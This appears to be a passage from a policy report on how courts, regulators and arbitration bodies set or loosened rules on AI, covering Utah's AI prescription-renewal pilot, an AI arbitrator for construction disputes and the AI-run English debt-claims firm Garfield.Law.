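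The Mississippi case had a further consequence on October 22, 2026, when the Fifth Circuit vacated the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had since issued against the diversity law and gave the case to another judge, as Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. The teachers' group that had won the original order didn't make the mistake, but was without an injunction 15 months after it.

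### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah, like other states, used to require a licensed clinician to approve prescription renewals. A 2024 law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to relax rules temporarily for companies testing AI products. In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, the company in the pilot described earlier, for software that renews prescriptions.

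A renewal works like this:

1. The patient confirms that he or she is in Utah, and the system retrieves the patient's prescription history.
2. The software asks the sort of questions a doctor would, for example about symptoms and side effects.
3. If the answers raise no concern, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor.

The service started with about 190 common drugs, mostly for chronic conditions, and charged $4 per renewal. It excluded injections and drugs for pain and attention deficit disorder. It can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software could act alone in that class.

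This is a sensible way to start, but 250 is a small number. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate in that class could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 12 bad renewals in every 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the doctors catch every mistake, and the experiments on automation bias suggest they won't. But delay also does harm, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment for three weeks may stop taking them.

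The AI office made the decision, not the doctors on Utah's medical licensing board. The board's chair, Alan Smith, wrote to the office on April 20 to call for the pilot's suspension, but the office went ahead.

Eleven organizations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards on July 30 to push state boards to oppose automated renewals until someone had reviewed whether they were legal and safe. The organizations included Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, a union that represents some health workers, and a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance.

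Critics of AI prescription renewals mainly argue that a renewal takes judgment, because the patient's condition may have changed, a blood test may be overdue, or a new drug may interact with the old one. They also point out that the published evidence comes largely from simulations and from the companies, in settings unlike those where patients now use the software. That criticism is strong, since Doctronic's best-known accuracy figure came from urgent-care visits, not renewals.

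The letter is less convincing on human review. The organizations warn that doctors under pressure tend to rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations, but they also want a licensed clinician to stay answerable for each renewal after a meaningful review. A hurried doctor who approves every request adds little safety. The organizations partly address this by asking boards to require records of when clinicians override or reject the software. Ideally, the records would also show how long each review took.

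The letter also does not compare the software with how people handle renewals now. In many clinics, a nurse or pharmacist renews routine prescriptions under a doctor's standing instructions, sometimes without speaking to the patient. Any independent test of the software should therefore give the same requests to an ordinary clinic. The letter cites no patient harmed by the pilot, but this is weak evidence of safety because a bad renewal may take months to show its effects.

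Doctronic said it had malpractice insurance covering the AI. The organizations reply that some AI companies protect themselves from liability by contract, and that patients may struggle to get the records they would need to prove what happened. They want companies to keep a record of the information the system had, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. A board could require this without stopping the pilot.

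The pilot was still going ahead, despite the board's objection, when the organizations wrote their letter. They asked technology officials to defer to licensing boards on questions of medical practice. The federation can't order Utah to do that, and its workgroup on AI used without direct supervision won't report until April 2027.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. The decision-maker has normally been a person, often a lawyer or an industry expert. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers arbitrations, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties want decided on documents alone, without a hearing.

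Both parties have to opt in. The case then goes through these steps:

1. Each party submits its claims and evidence.
2. The AI organizes the material and summarizes what each side is arguing.
3. The parties check the summary and correct anything it got wrong.
4. The AI analyzes the claims and drafts an award with reasons.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

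The association developed the system with the consulting firm McKinsey, using past construction awards and feedback from experienced arbitrators. A system can learn from these to write and reason like an arbitrator, but its agreement with past awards wouldn't prove that those awards were right.

The third step is the best part of the design. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to notice, but a roofing contractor will notice at once if the summary leaves out the email in which the owner approved the extra work. Few of the court policies described earlier rely on the parties in this way. However, the check comes before the AI weighs the evidence, so it can't correct a bad inference in the draft award.

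The change was mostly meant to reduce costs. If two companies are arguing over a $30,000 invoice, a few days of an arbitrator's time can use up a large part of the money at stake. But the saving comes largely from the arbitrator spending less time on the case, so one who read every document as closely as before wouldn't save much. The arbitrator's signature also matters more than a trial judge's, because American courts rarely overturn an arbitration award for errors of fact or law.

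Consent addresses some of these worries. The parties know about the AI beforehand, they can refuse it, and companies in the building trade can usually judge the risk. A customer or employee whose contract requires arbitration is in a weaker position. If a company put the agreement to use AI in the small print, consent would be a poor defense of AI arbitration.

California is moving the other way with Senate Bill 574, the ban on delegation described earlier. Once it takes effect in January 2027, a California arbitrator who signs an award that an AI reasoned out could have trouble showing that the AI made no part of the decision. The association could keep the first three steps and have the arbitrator decide before seeing a draft, but that would give up some of the saving.

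### An AI-based law firm in England

In England and Wales, only authorized people and firms may conduct a lawsuit for someone else. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, the AI-run firm mentioned earlier that handles small-debt claims. Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a physicist, founded the firm.

Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, the usual limit for small claims. The software reads the contract and the invoice, writes to the debtor and, if the debtor still doesn't pay, prepares the court claim and guides the client through the process up to trial. At launch, a polite reminder cost £2 and a formal letter threatening a claim cost £7.50.

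Most of these debts are too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A plumber owed £800 would spend all of it on four hours with a solicitor at £200 an hour, and the winner of a small claim usually can't recover those fees from the loser. The realistic alternatives to Garfield are therefore often to write off the debt or file a claim alone.

Before approving the firm, the regulator looked at how it would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with hallucinations. Those are tests of procedure, and it didn't make the firm beat solicitors in a trial. It did set or accept some clear limits:

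- The system may not propose case law.
- It may not take a step without the client's approval.
- Named solicitors answer for everything it produces, and the firm must carry the same insurance as any other.

Young planned to check all the output himself at first and only samples later. If the firm grows, those sample checks will matter far more than the client's approval, because a client such as a plumber can confirm the amount of an invoice but probably not the wording of a claim.

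The ban on citing case law is unusual among the rules in this report because it targets a specific, measured weakness. It also does little harm here, since most claims over unpaid invoices depend on what the contract says and whether the customer paid, and can succeed without citing a decision. It becomes a problem if the debtor raises a legal defense, because the client then has to answer it alone or hire someone. Models with a search tool now rarely invent sources, so the regulator could reasonably let Garfield cite cases found in a reliable database, at least if a solicitor reads them first.

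The firm's performance is hard to judge. Many debtors pay after any formal letter, so the number of debts it recovers is weak evidence. A better measure would compare its clients' results with those of similar creditors who wrote their own letters, and would also count the claims that courts rejected because of mistakes.

Someone should count wrongful claims as well. The debtor never agreed to use Garfield, may have no lawyer, and can lose by default after ignoring an unfamiliar court form. A £2 letter makes it worthwhile to pursue people who owe very little, and some who owe nothing. The regulator approved AI for the creditor, while New York's law hindered Upsolve's volunteers, who wanted to help debtors reply. The countries differ in many other ways, but the comparison shows that access to cheap help can depend on whether someone is the creditor or the debtor.

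### What moved each line

| Case | What prompted the change | Who decided | Evidence beforehand | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenstengel | A lawyer read out AI answers | One judge | One hearing | Argue without AI |
| Neals | An intern's errors | One judge | One opinion | Research and draft opinions |
| Wingate | A clerk's errors | One judge | One order | Review each draft a second time |
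| Utah | A company wanted to test its product | State AI office | Largely the company's own tests | Review early renewals and take doubtful cases |
| AI arbitrator | Cost of small disputes | Arbitration body, then both parties | Past awards and arbitrators' feedback | Review and sign the award |
| Garfield | Debts too small for a lawyer | Solicitors' regulator | The firm's procedures | Answer for the work |

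American courts changed their rules when they did because of scandals. Each judge acted on a single incident, without knowing how many other lawyers or clerks had used AI without trouble. The federal courts had no national count of problems with filings to offer either, and the Administrative Office of the United States Courts told Grassley that it knew of such incidents only anecdotally. A judge can't wait for a national study before dealing with a lawyer who won't stop reading from a phone. But a rule made that quickly tends to cover whatever the judge has just seen, and Rosenstengel's also covers uses she had no complaint about.

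Better AI contributed to the loosening of all three rules, since nobody could have sold these services with the software of 2020. It also contributed to the Illinois ban, because a chatbot that took ten minutes to answer or couldn't search a case file would have been no use to Applewhite at the lectern. As the tools get faster, judges will probably have to rule on more uses that nobody thought to forbid.

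Better models alone don't explain these changes, because the same models were available to courts and companies everywhere and most licensing rules stayed as they were. In England and in arbitration, decision-makers had a reason to accept some risk in low-value disputes, because a human professional cost too much for the work. Cost also mattered in Utah, but less than who made the decision. The state's AI office and its medical licensing board disagreed about the same product. The office exists partly to let companies test AI, while the board exists to supervise doctors. If the board had held the power to grant the waiver, the pilot would probably have stopped in April.

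These cases all made the news, so they may make scandals and novel products look more important than they are. Samsung's return to ChatGPT drew less attention than its ban, and many employers must have changed their lists without announcing it. A fairer study would take a few hundred rules from 2023, trace each one to the present, and ask the people who wrote it why they changed it or left it alone.
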